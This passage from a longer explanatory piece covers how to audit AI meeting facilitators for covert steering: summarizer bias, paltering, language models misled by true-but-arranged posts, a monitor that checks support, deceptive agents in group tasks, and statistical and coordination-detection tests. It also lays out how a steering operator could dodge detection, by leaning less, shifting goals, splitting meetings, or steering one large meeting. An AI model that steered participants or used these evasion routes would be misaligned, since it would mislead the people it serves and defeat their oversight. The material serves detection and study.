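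Their article presents an argument, not an experiment, but it cites research showing that summarizers give extra weight to certain positions and phrases. A slanted summary therefore doesn't show who slanted it. Suppose Ruth says, "The key takeaway is that two hospitals have already signed up," and repeats it before the vote. A neutral facilitator might put her point at the top of the recap and omit Petra's longer, more hesitant remark about smartphones. A facilitator that repeats what participants emphasize can also steer the group unintentionally, as may have happened with the restated proposals in the charity experiment.

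To tell the two explanations apart, the auditor can remove the cue phrases and repetitions from the transcript and run the same summarizer several times. If Ruth's point usually moves down or disappears, her wording probably put it at the top. If the recap still favours A, the auditor can swap the two sides' wording, giving Petra's objection the "key takeaway" label and Ruth's praise the hesitant phrasing. A summarizer that responds only to wording should then favour Petra's objection.

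Even if the summary clearly changes with the wording, that doesn't show that Ruth was manipulating the software. People said "the key point is" long before meetings had AI notetakers, and being brief and putting the main point first is often good advice. The foundation can reduce the advantage of such wording without judging anyone's motives by choosing a summarizer that gives less weight to cue phrases and repetition, two of the defences that Evron and Schneier describe. It can also let the reviewers correct the recap before they vote, so that Petra and Mara can restore their objections.

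## True statements selected and ordered to mislead

A group can come to believe something false even when nobody says anything false, because people connect statements they hear together. Language models do this too. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave a model seven posts about the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts placed a police officer at the scene when the attack began and later reported his death. In all five runs, the model accepted the claim that he was the first victim. No post said so, and neither fact reveals the order of the deaths, but the model treated his early appearance in the story as if it meant he died early.

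### Paltering

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) study how people palter, or actively use true statements to create a false impression. In their example, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate but tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest had interviews. Both statements are true, but she will probably conclude that somebody else could take the job.

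*When intents to educate can misinform* (Powell, Bian and Markman, 2020) uses the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation to explain why this works. Listeners assume that speakers say what is relevant, have evidence for it, put it clearly and give as much information as the listener needs. The candidate therefore assumes that the number of applicants is relevant to her negotiating position. Someone who palters breaks these norms secretly and lets the listener infer the rest.

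*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the paltering paper, reports an experiment in which 261 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could either admit the problems or lie, and 56% lied. The others could either admit them or say, truthfully, that the car drove smoothly and had started in very cold weather the week before. In this second group, 73% chose the misleading truth, although it paid no better than the lie.

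In another experiment, pairs negotiated over land that the buyer secretly planned to develop commercially. The researchers told some buyers to answer questions about their plans honestly and others to palter, for instance by saying they had only ever built homes. In the paltering group, 83% of sellers wrongly believed the buyer would build homes, compared with 38% in the honest group, where some buyers paltered anyway. In a repeat of the experiment with a bonus for reaching a deal, buyers told to palter made 24% more profit.

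Francesca Gino, a co-author of the published article, has faced allegations of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who collected the article's data, three of the other four authors say Gino collected none for its main experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

Paltering can also happen by accident. Powell's team studied the American Diabetes Association's website, which told readers that diabetes made them no more likely to get "a cold or another illness". It mentioned only later that people with diabetes who catch flu are more likely to develop serious complications. Reading such explanations lowered people's scores on a test of diabetes knowledge. The researchers reordered and trimmed the explanations, keeping their main content, and the new versions were informative. A misleading arrangement of facts is therefore weak evidence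 that a facilitator meant to mislead.

### How often models supply the missing link

Hu and colleagues used 1,090 false or unverified rumours from six news events, including a hostage siege in Sydney and the Germanwings plane crash. A team of language models selected true reports, arranged them into posts that suggested a rumour without stating it, and checked the posts against the sources. Fourteen models, including GPT-4.1-mini, which had built the posts, then read them, wrote their conclusions, and judged whether the posts supported the rumour.

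Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-3B, at 55%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 42%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so current models may do better. Order contributed to the effect. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, acceptance fell from 77% to 70% when the researchers removed the step that split the story into posts and sequenced them.

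The posts clearly changed the models' answers. In a follow-up, three small models called the rumours true at most 6% of the time when told to judge from the evidence but given no posts, and 57–89% of the time after reading the posts. However, the main test probably overstates the problem for two reasons. The models had to answer "true" or "false" and could not say they were unsure. Some posts may also have come close to stating the rumour. For example, one rumour was that a gunman in Ottawa had converted to Islam, and one draft mentioned reports of his conversion.

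The published rates also seem to come from fewer than 1,090 rumours. The paper lists 126 rumours about Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view, but nearly all the commercial models' rates for that event are exact multiples of one-thirtieth, which fits six rumours tested five times each. The rates for all six events fit a total of 158 rumours, the size of a set without duplicates that the researchers used in later tests. A set of 158 is still enough to show a widespread weakness, but the results for single events are less certain than they look.

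The January version of *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible. The evidence is mixed. In the November figures, telling two small models to reason step by step raised acceptance by 3 and 7 percentage points, but GPT-4.1 accepted fewer rumours than its smallest variant, GPT-4.1-nano (66% against 86%).

Adding more readers did not solve the problem. When five copies of a model voted, the majority accepted 60–75% of the rumours, depending on the model family. A judge model that saw the posts and all five reports accepted 58–70%. The five copies had read the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence. The judge was also a poor choice, since the same model, used as an ordinary reader, had accepted 77% of the rumours.

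### Why the most influential message may be innocent

An auditor might try to find the misleading message by measuring how much each message changes a reader's mind. Hu's team measured this as "belief pull", which is the log odds a model gave the rumour after reading one post alone, minus the log odds it gave with no posts. If the probability rises from 20% to 50%, the log odds rise from −1.4 to 0, so the post's pull is 1.4.

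Removing the most influential post reversed a "true" verdict in 15.5% of the misleading sets of posts, compared with 4.8% for removing another post at random. But inserting the same posts into ordinary reporting on the same event hardly changed average belief, so a post's influence came partly from the posts around it.

A message's influence also doesn't show whether it is misleading or good evidence. In the police officer's case, the most influential post might well be the report of his death, which is true. The mistake is inferring the order of the deaths from that report, and deleting the report would remove a fact that readers need.

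The researchers tested this in artificial worlds where they knew every relation between events. If one post says X came before Y and another says Y came before Z, then X must have come before Z. Some sets of posts established their conclusion this way, while others only suggested it. For each set, the researchers measured how much the posts differed in pull. They chose an alarm level that 10% of sets of short, bare facts would exceed. Across three models, 73–100% of the misleading narratives exceeded it, but so did 81–100% of the narratives whose conclusions were fully supported.

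### How Grounded Monitor works

Hu and colleagues therefore built Grounded Monitor, which checks what the posts establish and ignores how persuasive they are. It must be told which claim to check. A language model then gives each post one of four labels. For the claim "The airport has closed", the labels would work like this:

- **Grounds:** if the post is accurate, the claim must be true. An official closure notice would qualify.
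- **Abductive:** the post makes the claim plausible but doesn't establish it, as with a report of stranded passengers.
- **Undermines:** the post is evidence against the claim, such as a report of planes landing.
- **Irrelevant:** the post has no bearing on the claim.

The monitor next calculates how strongly the posts promote the claim:

salience = (grounds + abductive − undermines) / (half the number of posts, rounded up)

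It limits the result to between 0 and 1. The alarm goes off if salience is at least 0.5 and no post has the label "grounds". With seven posts, the divisor is 4, so two suggestive posts are enough if nothing counts against the claim.

The alarm went off for 91.1% of the misleading sets and only 4.4% of sets of ordinary posts from the same events. That comparison was easy because the researchers picked the ordinary posts at random, and few of them concerned the rumour. A harder test used the same persuasive procedure to arrange posts for 80 true claims. Only 38.8% of these sets contained a post that established the claim. Most of the other 49 would have triggered the alarm too, since salience averaged 0.89 across all 80. An honest advocate's statements in a meeting are more like the sets for true claims than like randomly chosen posts.

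When the alarm went off, the researchers warned the model that the claim lacked direct support and told it to answer "uncertain" if the posts only suggested the claim. Four models judged 158 rumours and the 80 true claims. A decision counted as correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the original names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points after the researchers replaced the names with fictional ones and regenerated the posts.

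Much of this gain may come from greater caution. Two-thirds of the claims were rumours, so a model that accepted nothing would have scored 66.4%. With the monitor, the four models scored 68.3–76.8% in the fictional version and less in the original one. The baseline also had no "uncertain" option, so the gain reflects both the warning and the extra option. A fairer test would offer that option in both conditions and separately report how many true claims the models rejected.

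### Conclusions that need several messages

The rule has a more basic problem, which is that it never combines posts. Suppose three reviewers write:

- "A's team is asking for €180,000."
- "Maintenance would cost another €30,000."
- "We can't spend more than €200,000 on any project."

Together, these three statements prove that the foundation can't pay for A with maintenance included. None proves it alone, so the monitor should label all three abductive. Salience is then 3 divided by 2, capped at 1, and the alarm goes off even though the conclusion follows by simple arithmetic.

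Hu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Only eight true claims in their sample interpreted the evidence, such as the claim that a plane had descended rapidly, and the monitor found direct support for two of them. They suggest, but haven't tested, an extended version that would list the premises a conclusion needs, link each to a message and check the reasoning between them. Until someone tests it, an auditor should respond to an alarm by looking for a missing premise, and dismiss the alarm if the messages together supply it.

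### One false witness

A group that combines its evidence well can still fail if one piece is false. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses 120 computer-generated stories, adapted from an existing benchmark, in which characters move an object from place to place. Five agents running on the same model each saw some of the moves, and they could work out the object's final location only by combining what they had seen. Two agents saw the last move, and in half of the runs one of them tried to mislead the group.

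In one story, Hannah and Lucas both see a turnip moved from a green bottle to a green pantry. Hannah then falsely claims it was moved back to the bottle. Mason, who missed the last move, truthfully says he last saw the turnip in the bottle, which seems to support her. When all the agents were honest, most of the four other agents found the right location in 72.5% of runs. With one deceiver, that fell to 14.2%.

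This overstates how badly the agents reasoned. The testimony in the deceptive runs was designed to fit two endings, one in which Hannah was unreliable and one in which Lucas was, so "unknown" was a sensible answer for anyone who had not seen the last move. The agents failed more clearly in about half of the runs without a correct majority, where most of them chose the false location.

The false testimony alone caused most of the drop in correct majorities. With GPT-5.5, the other agents reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 runs when the key witness left without saying anything, in 37 when the witness gave false testimony and then left, and in 31 when the witness stayed to argue. Honest agents kept repeating the false account.

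Yan and colleagues conclude that systems should distinguish first-hand evidence from repetition and check where each claim came from. Otherwise, three agents repeating what Hannah said look like three witnesses. But tracking origins won't show which witness is lying, and these agents still failed even though they already had a public list that separated direct observations from messages from others. When three outside observers joined the discussion, they often went back to the original testimony. False majorities fell by 90%, but correct majorities also became less common because the groups more often remained undecided.

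### A support check for the grants panel

The auditor should first use the reasons the reviewers gave for their votes to establish what they concluded. An auditor who guesses could too easily pick a conclusion that makes the facilitator look bad. Suppose the reasons include the three below.

| Conclusion | Messages behind it | Link the reader must add | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A costs least per patient | The facilitator's opening | None | Yes, if the figure is right |
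| A will need more money after the first year | Omar's point about maintenance | Apps need maintenance | Yes, with an ordinary assumption |
| A is ready for the whole region | Working pilot, two hospitals, lowest cost | What worked for 40 patients will work for everyone | No |

Under Grounded Monitor's rule, the result for the third conclusion depends on which messages the auditor includes. If each fact in the facilitator's opening counts as one message, there are three abductive messages and no undermining ones, so the alarm goes off. Adding the reviewers' four objections as undermining messages makes salience (3 − 4) / 4, which the limit raises to 0, so the alarm does not go off. The objections don't make the opening less selective, so the auditor should check the facilitator's messages separately as well as the whole discussion.

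For each important claim, the auditor should also record who made it first, whether that person had direct knowledge, and who repeated it. If the facilitator, Ruth and Mara all mention the low cost per patient but took it from A's application, the panel has only one source for it. If that figure comes from the pilot, Nils's point about the 40 patients weakens this claim too, although the first row of the table looked sound.

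Unsupported conclusions are common in honest meetings, so the auditor should run the same check on B and C, using people who don't know which project the operator favours. Suppose reviewers also assumed that the mobile clinic could reach every village, and the facilitator asked them for evidence but didn't ask for any when they made a similar assumption about A. That difference in treatment is better evidence of steering than the unsupported conclusion about A.

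## Pooling weak evidence across messages and meetings

Fair facilitators sometimes leave an assumption about A unchallenged or invite one of its supporters to speak last, so an auditor learns little from one such event. But if a facilitator favors the same side across many messages, the small signs add up faster than the noise. An auditor can calculate how many messages or meetings are needed to detect the bias.

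### Why small leans add up

Suppose coders rate how much each facilitator message helps or hurts A, without knowing the operator's favourite. The auditor then subtracts from each rating the average for fair facilitators' messages in similar meetings. A fair facilitator's adjusted ratings average zero, and a steering facilitator's average d, called the lean. Individual ratings vary around the average with standard deviation s, mostly because messages respond to what the reviewers have just said.

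After n messages, the total push towards A is n × d. The noise grows more slowly, because high and low ratings partly cancel. If the messages are independent, their variances add up to n × s², so the standard deviation of the total is s × √n. Dividing the push by the noise gives:

signal = (n × d) / (s × √n) = d × √n / s

Here are the results for a lean one-fifth the size of the noise (d/s = 0.2), with push and noise in units of s.

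| Messages | Total push | Noise | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 40 | 14.1 | 2.8 |
| 800 | 160 | 28.3 | 5.7 |

The usual test, set out in the textbook chapter *Power and Sample Size*, rejects innocence at the 5% level if the observed signal is above 1.96 or below −1.96. *Testing Statistical Hypotheses* (Lehmann and Romano, 2022) covers the theory in depth. The observed signal varies by about 1 around its expected value, so with 20 messages the test's power, or chance of detecting a real effect, is only about 14% for this lean. With 200 messages, it rises to about 81%.

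For 80% power, the expected signal must be about 2.8, which takes 197 messages at this lean. Half the lean takes about four times as many, or 785. A facilitator can therefore delay detection by leaning less, but if it pursues the same goal for long enough, an auditor will have enough data to detect it.

Researchers who study hidden messages in images have found a similar relationship. According to the review *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a sender with an imperfect hiding method must keep the total hidden content proportional to the square root of the number of images, or detection becomes nearly certain. Likewise, to keep its signal at 0.9 over 200 messages, a facilitator would have to cut its lean from 0.2 to about 0.06, which would reduce its total push from 40 to about 13.

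### Messages from one meeting are not independent

Messages in the same meeting share a panel, a set of projects and a mood. If A happens to be a strong project, many of the facilitator's messages will favour it for that reason alone. The within-meeting correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two ratings from one meeting are than two from different meetings. With m messages per meeting, the effective number of independent messages is:

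effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 20 messages per meeting and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1.95. The 200 messages count as about 103 independent messages, and the signal falls from 2.8 to 2.0, which gives the auditor about an even chance of detecting the lean.

Adding meetings helps more than making them longer. If all 200 messages came from a single meeting, they would count as only 18 independent messages, and no single meeting, however long, could count as more than 20.

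These figures also assume that the auditor knows the exact average score of fair facilitators' messages. If the auditor has to estimate that average from an equally large set of other facilitators' messages, the noise rises by a factor of √2 and the signal-to-noise ratio falls again, from 2.0 to 1.4.

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) shows how much dependence between turns can matter in practice. A language-model judge had labelled each AI reply in 202 conversations between people and AI systems for manipulation and two other behaviours. Schessl ran 113 tests of whether measurable features of the text were associated with these labels. When the tests treated every turn as independent, 65 associations were significant after a standard correction for multiple testing. Of these, 30 (46%) were no longer significant when the tests allowed for dependence.

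One running total correlated with manipulation at 0.186 across 11,395 turns, but the association did not hold up. Treating conversations rather than turns as the independent units raised the p-value to 0.059, and the correlation within conversations was only 0.024. Most of the association came from differences between conversations. For example, some had both higher totals and more manipulation throughout.

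Some of the failures may be real effects that the stricter test missed. The 46% failure rate is specific to this collection, where one of the four users supplied 79% of the turns. In three public collections of conversations, the failure rates were 0%, 0% and 5%.

Schessl used two corrections. One adjusts the number of turns for similarity between neighbouring turns, and on its own it would have passed all 65 associations. The other, a bootstrap that resamples whole conversations, accounted for all the failures. For the grants facilitator, it would work like this:

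1. Draw meetings at random from the facilitator's record, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Pool all the messages from the drawn meetings and calculate the average lean.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Find the share of repeats in which the lean points the opposite way from the original, and double it to get an approximate p-value.

The method keeps each meeting whole, which preserves the similarities among its messages. It can still produce too many false alarms when there are few meetings. With only ten, it is simpler to calculate one average per meeting and run a t-test on the ten averages, which raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.26.

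Another option is to use clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests of language models. They treat a meeting's messages as one observation if the messages are perfectly correlated, as separate observations if they are uncorrelated, and as something in between if they are partly correlated. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological slant in language models, found that its large, consistent effects survived this kind of correction but several small ones did not. Steering effects are often small, so an auditor should expect to lose some apparent findings.

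The auditor should also avoid making ratings depend on one another, so a judge that rates the facilitator's messages shouldn't see its earlier ratings. Schessl's judge saw its own five previous annotations with each batch of turns, which may have made neighbouring labels more alike.

### How many panels it takes to see a shift in outcomes

Transcripts can show that a facilitator leaned towards A, but only outcomes can show that the lean made a difference. Suppose panels divide a budget among projects, and A's share varies from panel to panel with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The auditor compares panels run by the suspected facilitator with panels run by another, and wants 80% power to detect a 5-point shift at the 5% level. The number of panels needed in each arm is:

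panels per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / 5)² ≈ 142

The 1.96 is the cut-off, the 0.84 gives 80% power, and the 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both averages. Detecting a 2.5-point shift takes about 566 panels per arm, and a small foundation may never hold that many.

Steering is even harder to detect if the foundation records only which project won. If the facilitator raised the favourite's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, an auditor would need about 1,560 panels per arm to detect it. Budget shares, scores or full rankings contain more information than a winner's name, so the foundation should keep them.

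Adjusting for the reviewers' earlier views can reduce the number of panels needed. If A's share before the meeting has a correlation of 0.6 with its share afterwards, the adjustment removes 36% of the variance and lowers the requirement from 142 panels per arm to 91.

An auditor usually needs fewer meetings to detect a difference between facilitators in their messages than in their panels' funding decisions. With the lean of 0.2 and the within-meeting correlation of 0.05, an auditor would need 39 meetings per arm to detect the difference between two facilitators' messages. An auditor may therefore find that a facilitator favours A long before there is enough evidence to tell whether panels fund A more often as a result.

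The charity study used a similar calculation for its main outcome, consensus. Each group experienced every condition and so served as its own comparison, which removes the factor of 2:

groups = (z + 0.84)² / (effect size)²

z is the cut-off after adjusting for the number of planned comparisons, and the effect size is in standard deviations. The table shows the formula's results for both studies and the approximate power with the groups that finished.

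| | Comparing models | Comparing strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Planned comparisons | 3 | 2 |
| Cut-off (z) | 2.39 | 2.24 |
| Effect size sought | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Groups required | 86 | 264 |
| Groups that finished | 68 | 225 |
| Power with those groups | 69% | 73% |

Parisi and colleagues recruited enough people for 86 and 265 groups, but excluded any group in which somebody dropped out. An auditor planning a similar study should recruit perhaps a quarter more groups than the formula requires.

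The study had less power to detect steering than to detect consensus. Each group discussed each charity once, under one condition, so only about 75 groups per condition discussed any given charity in the larger study. If a charity's share had a standard deviation of 15 points across groups, a comparison of 75 groups per condition would have 80% power only for shifts of about 7 points or more. The largest reported shift was 5.5 points. When power is low, results that reach significance tend to overstate the true effect, so an auditor shouldn't plan a study around a shift of 5.5 points.

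### Shuffling whole meetings

The calculations so far rely on approximations that can fail when there are few meetings or the ratings are oddly distributed. A permutation test needs fewer assumptions, but the auditor must keep each meeting's messages together when shuffling them between facilitators. Shuffling messages individually would make dependent messages look independent.

If the foundation assigned facilitators to meetings at random, the auditor can shuffle the facilitators' names across whole meetings. For example, if the suspected facilitator ran six meetings and another facilitator ran six, there are 924 ways to divide the twelve into two groups of six. For each division, the auditor calculates the difference in average lean between the groups. If only 20 of the 924 divisions give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 2%.

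When there is no second facilitator, the auditor can instead compare the operator's favourites with projects chosen at random. Suppose each of ten panels considered three projects, and contracts show which one the operator favoured in each panel. Coders rate how much the facilitator's messages helped each project, and the auditor adds up the ratings for the ten favourites. The auditor then does the same for random selections of one project per panel, of which 59,049 are possible. If the favourites' total is higher than 99% of the random totals, chance is an unlikely explanation.

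This version assumes that the favourites would be typical projects if nobody had steered. If the operator only partners with strong applicants, even a fair facilitator may speak of them more warmly, so the auditor should adjust for the reviewers' written scores. The test also needs enough meetings. With two panels of three projects each, there are only nine combinations, so the p-value can't be lower than 11%.

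### Testing many topics and directions

An auditor who doesn't know what the operator wants may test every project, topic and measure. With the charity study's 18 comparisons, about one false alarm is expected, and the chance of at least one is about 60% if the tests are independent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 18 tests a p-value must be below 0.0028 to count as significant. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17 and so on, stopping at the first one that isn't significant. Both methods keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%.

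The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/18, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/18, and so on. It then accepts the largest p-value that passes and all the smaller ones. Suppose the three smallest of 18 p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.008, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni and Holm accept only the first, while Benjamini–Hochberg accepts all three. An auditor choosing which facilitators to investigate could reasonably use Benjamini–Hochberg, but Holm's method is better for a public accusation.

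The correction has to cover every test the auditor ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, runs all the comparisons and corrects them together, so that nobody can report only the most interesting few. The order of corrections also matters. In Schessl's simulations, screening with p-values that ignored dependence and then checking the results that passed one by one gave an average share of false findings as high as 68%. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg to p-values that already allowed for dependence kept that share below 4%.

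The tests may also not be independent, because money given to one charity is unavailable to the others. A permutation test can allow for this. In each shuffle, the auditor records only the largest of the 18 results. After all the shuffles, the auditor compares the largest real result with the recorded values.

### Monitoring as meetings happen

A foundation may want to check its facilitator after every meeting instead of waiting for a hundred. But each time it repeats an ordinary test, it adds another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who applies the 5% cut-off after each of ten equal batches of data has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential tests account for these repeated checks.

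**Wald's test.** Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for quality control in manufacturing. It compares two specific hypotheses. Suppose that the operator's favourite opens one meeting in three if the facilitator is fair and one in two if it is steering. The auditor starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after every meeting:

- If the favourite opens, multiply the ratio by (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5.
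- If another project opens, multiply it by (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75.

For a false positive rate of about 5% and 80% power, the auditor declares steering when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16 and clears the facilitator when it falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. Seven openings in a row would raise the ratio to 17 and end the test. On average, the test takes roughly 32 meetings if the facilitator is steering and 24 if not. A test with a fixed number of meetings would need about 52.

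**Cumulative sums.** Wald's test assumes that the facilitator either steered from the start or never did. If the operator signs a deal with A's team after two years of fair meetings, those meetings count as evidence of innocence or may already have ended the test. A cumulative-sum chart forgets an innocent past. After each meeting, the auditor updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + meeting score − k)

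The meeting score is the facilitator's average lean in that meeting, divided by the standard deviation of that average in fair meetings. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the chart should detect. With 20 messages per meeting and the earlier figures, steering would raise the average score from 0 to 0.64, so k should be 0.32. If the alarm goes off at a total of 5, a standard approximation gives one false alarm every 230 fair meetings and detection about 14 meetings after steering begins. A higher alarm level would make false alarms rarer but detection slower. A foundation with 100 facilitators should raise it, because at 5 it would get a false alarm roughly once for every two meetings each facilitator runs.

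**Betting tests.** *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) uses a method that doesn't require the auditor to specify the size of the lean. The auditor starts with one imaginary unit of money and bets on each new result, using only earlier results to choose the bet. If the facilitator is fair, the money is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the total at any time and stop once it reaches 20. The expected wait is roughly proportional to one over the square of the lean, as is the sample size needed for a fixed-sample test.

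To allow for dependence between messages in the same meeting, the auditor can bet on one score per meeting. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models understand financial charts, does the same with whole episodes. It also runs two bets, one in each direction, because the direction of the effect is unknown. This can double the false positive rate, so an auditor who wants 5% overall should require each bet to reach 40 units.

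When there are several streams of results, such as one for each foundation that uses the facilitator, we also have to decide how to combine them. The table compares the rules for doing this in two invented cases, each with ten streams.

| Rule | Alarm level | One stream has 300 units, nine have 0.7 | All ten have 1.5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest stream (Bonferroni) | 200 | 300: alarm | 1.5: no alarm |
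| Average | 20 | 30.6: alarm | 1.5: no alarm |
| Product | 20 | 12.1: no alarm | 57.7: alarm |
| Half average, half product | 20 | 21.4: alarm | 29.6: alarm |

Multiplying the evidence from all streams works best when many lean slightly, while taking the largest value or the average works best when only one or two lean strongly. Bharti and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 250 streams. The product typically raised an alarm within 50 rounds when three-quarters of the streams were biased, but failed to raise one within 1,000 rounds when only a few were. The half-and-half rule came close to the best method in both cases, so it suits an auditor who doesn't know how widespread the steering is. But multiplying is valid only if the streams are independent.

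### When pooling fails

Pooling works best when a facilitator pursues one known goal across many meetings, and the auditor can link those meetings and compare them with a stable baseline. An operator can try to break any of these conditions to avoid detection, and some may fail by accident.

If a facilitator's goal changes between meetings, the auditor can pool the leans towards each meeting's favourite only by knowing which option the facilitator favoured in each. Without that knowledge, if the facilitator favours technology in six meetings out of ten and opposes it in the other four, the leans mostly cancel, and a pooled signal of 2.0 falls to 0.4.

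The auditor can instead square each meeting's score before adding the scores, so that leans in opposite directions don't cancel. This needs far more data. Ten meetings would give a signal of about 0.9, and it would take about 100 to reach 2.9. Fair meetings that differ a lot from one another would also raise the total, so a high result is weaker evidence of steering.

An auditor who doesn't know the direction of the steering can still test for each possible goal, if those goals can be listed. With 1,000 goals, a Bonferroni correction raises the z-score cut-off from 1.96 to about 4.06, so the auditor needs about three times as much data for the same power. The auditor can't test for goals that aren't on the list.

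Auditors can pool evidence effectively only if they know which meetings share an operator. An operator could run ten panels for ten foundations under ten product names. Each foundation would then see only one meeting, with an expected signal of 0.64, and would have no reason to suspect anything. Pooling ten steered meetings with ten from an unrelated fair facilitator would also weaken the signal, from 2.0 to 1.4. Foundations could make meetings easier to link correctly by requiring vendors to disclose who operates each facilitator and which model it uses.

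**The baseline drifts.** Applications for phone apps may improve from year to year, or a software update may make every facilitator more enthusiastic about the first project. An outdated baseline creates errors, which pooling amplifies along with real leans. If the baseline is wrong by 0.05 standard deviations per message, the false signal is 0.5 after ten meetings but reaches 2.3 after 200, enough to make a fair facilitator look guilty. More data from the suspected facilitator would make the mistake look more certain. The auditor should compare the suspected facilitator with others working in the same weeks, and update the baseline as their behaviour changes.

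Pooling a facilitator's meetings doesn't help an auditor detect subtle steering in just one of them. An operator might run 99 fair panels and steer only the one with the largest grant. The expected signal would be 0.06 averaged over all 100 meetings, which is practically invisible, and only 0.64 in the steered meeting alone. An auditor could detect a much stronger lean in one meeting, but evidence of a subtle one has to come from examining that meeting in other ways.

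## Detecting several participants who act together

If Mara, Omar and Ruth secretly agreed to support A, an auditor who examines them one at a time may find nothing. Researchers who study influence operations (organized efforts to sway opinion through many social-media accounts) have the same problem, so they look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent.

### Coordination networks

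Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general way to do this and applied it to five influence campaigns, on subjects including US elections, the Hong Kong protests and cryptocurrencies. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, reviewed 125 papers and found that methods based on networks all follow the same steps:

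1. Choose which accounts to study, often the most active ones.
2. Connect any two accounts that did the same thing, such as posting the same link, and give the connection a weight based on how similar their behaviour was.
3. Remove connections that could easily have arisen by chance.
4. Search what remains for clusters, meaning groups of accounts with strong connections to one another.

The accounts in a cluster need never have interacted. A common weight is cosine similarity. If two accounts posted n₁ and n₂ different links, and c of those links were the same, then:

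similarity = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Two accounts that each posted 20 links, ten of them in common, have a similarity of 0.5. If each had posted 200 links, ten shared links would give a similarity of only 0.05. Many methods also give rare links more weight, because two strangers are more likely to share the day's biggest news story than the same obscure blog post.

The same steps work with other signals, such as identical text, similar images or matching hashtags. Many methods count a match only if both accounts acted within a set time of each other, which ranges from one second to more than a week. Short limits suit tightly organized campaigns, while detecting looser human movements requires longer ones. Requiring two matches at once, such as the same link and the same hashtag, makes coincidental matches less likely but misses milder coordination.

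Removing chance connections is the hardest step. Researchers often pick a similarity threshold arbitrarily, and Mannocci's group say the field still lacks well-defined models of how similar independent accounts would be. Without those models, researchers can't tell how unusual a similarity of 0.5 is.

Even a real cluster may involve no deception. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organized to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and not attend. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this as "coordinated inauthentic behavior", partly because the teenagers used no fake accounts. Three reviewers who collude under their own names would also fall outside that definition. A cluster can also form without anyone organizing it. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and shared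 identities can align people's behaviour.

### Detectors tested on planted campaigns

Researchers rarely know which real accounts belong to a campaign, so they can't easily measure how often a detector fails. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) solved this by adding their own campaigns to 1.07 million real messages from 195 public Telegram channels (feeds that broadcast to subscribers). The messages were posted between March and August 2025, during the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts.

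A language model wrote the campaigns, which existed only in the researchers' files. A typical campaign had ten invented channels, each imitating the style of a real channel. Every day, each channel published ten ordinary posts about the news and four that pushed a fictional story, such as one about a made-up relief group diverting aid. The 20 campaigns varied in size, timing and wording. In some, all the channels copied one text, while in others they paraphrased it, wrote half the versions in Russian, or retold the story in their own voices.

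Five detectors compared the channels by identical text, shared links, timing, similar wording and similar meaning. Each counted the matches between two channels and adjusted for how much those channels posted, much like the formula above. Without that adjustment, large news channels covering the same events ranked as more suspicious than the campaign.

The table shows how often a randomly chosen campaign channel ranked above a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the average number of campaign channels among the ten channels the meaning detector ranked highest.

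| Campaign | Same text | Same link | Timing | Wording | Meaning | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, posted within five minutes | 100% | 51% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Paraphrased, posted within five minutes | 41% | 49% | 95% | 86% | 100% | 10 |
| Paraphrased, spread over six hours | 41% | 49% | 43% | 88% | 100% | 10 |
| Same, with a shared link | 45% | 100% | 43% | 98% | 100% | 10 |
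| Paraphrased, spread out, one vague post a day | 42% | 51% | 44% | 75% | 94% | 1 |
| Own voices, spread out, one vague post a day | 42% | 49% | 54% | 87% | 87% | 0.3 |

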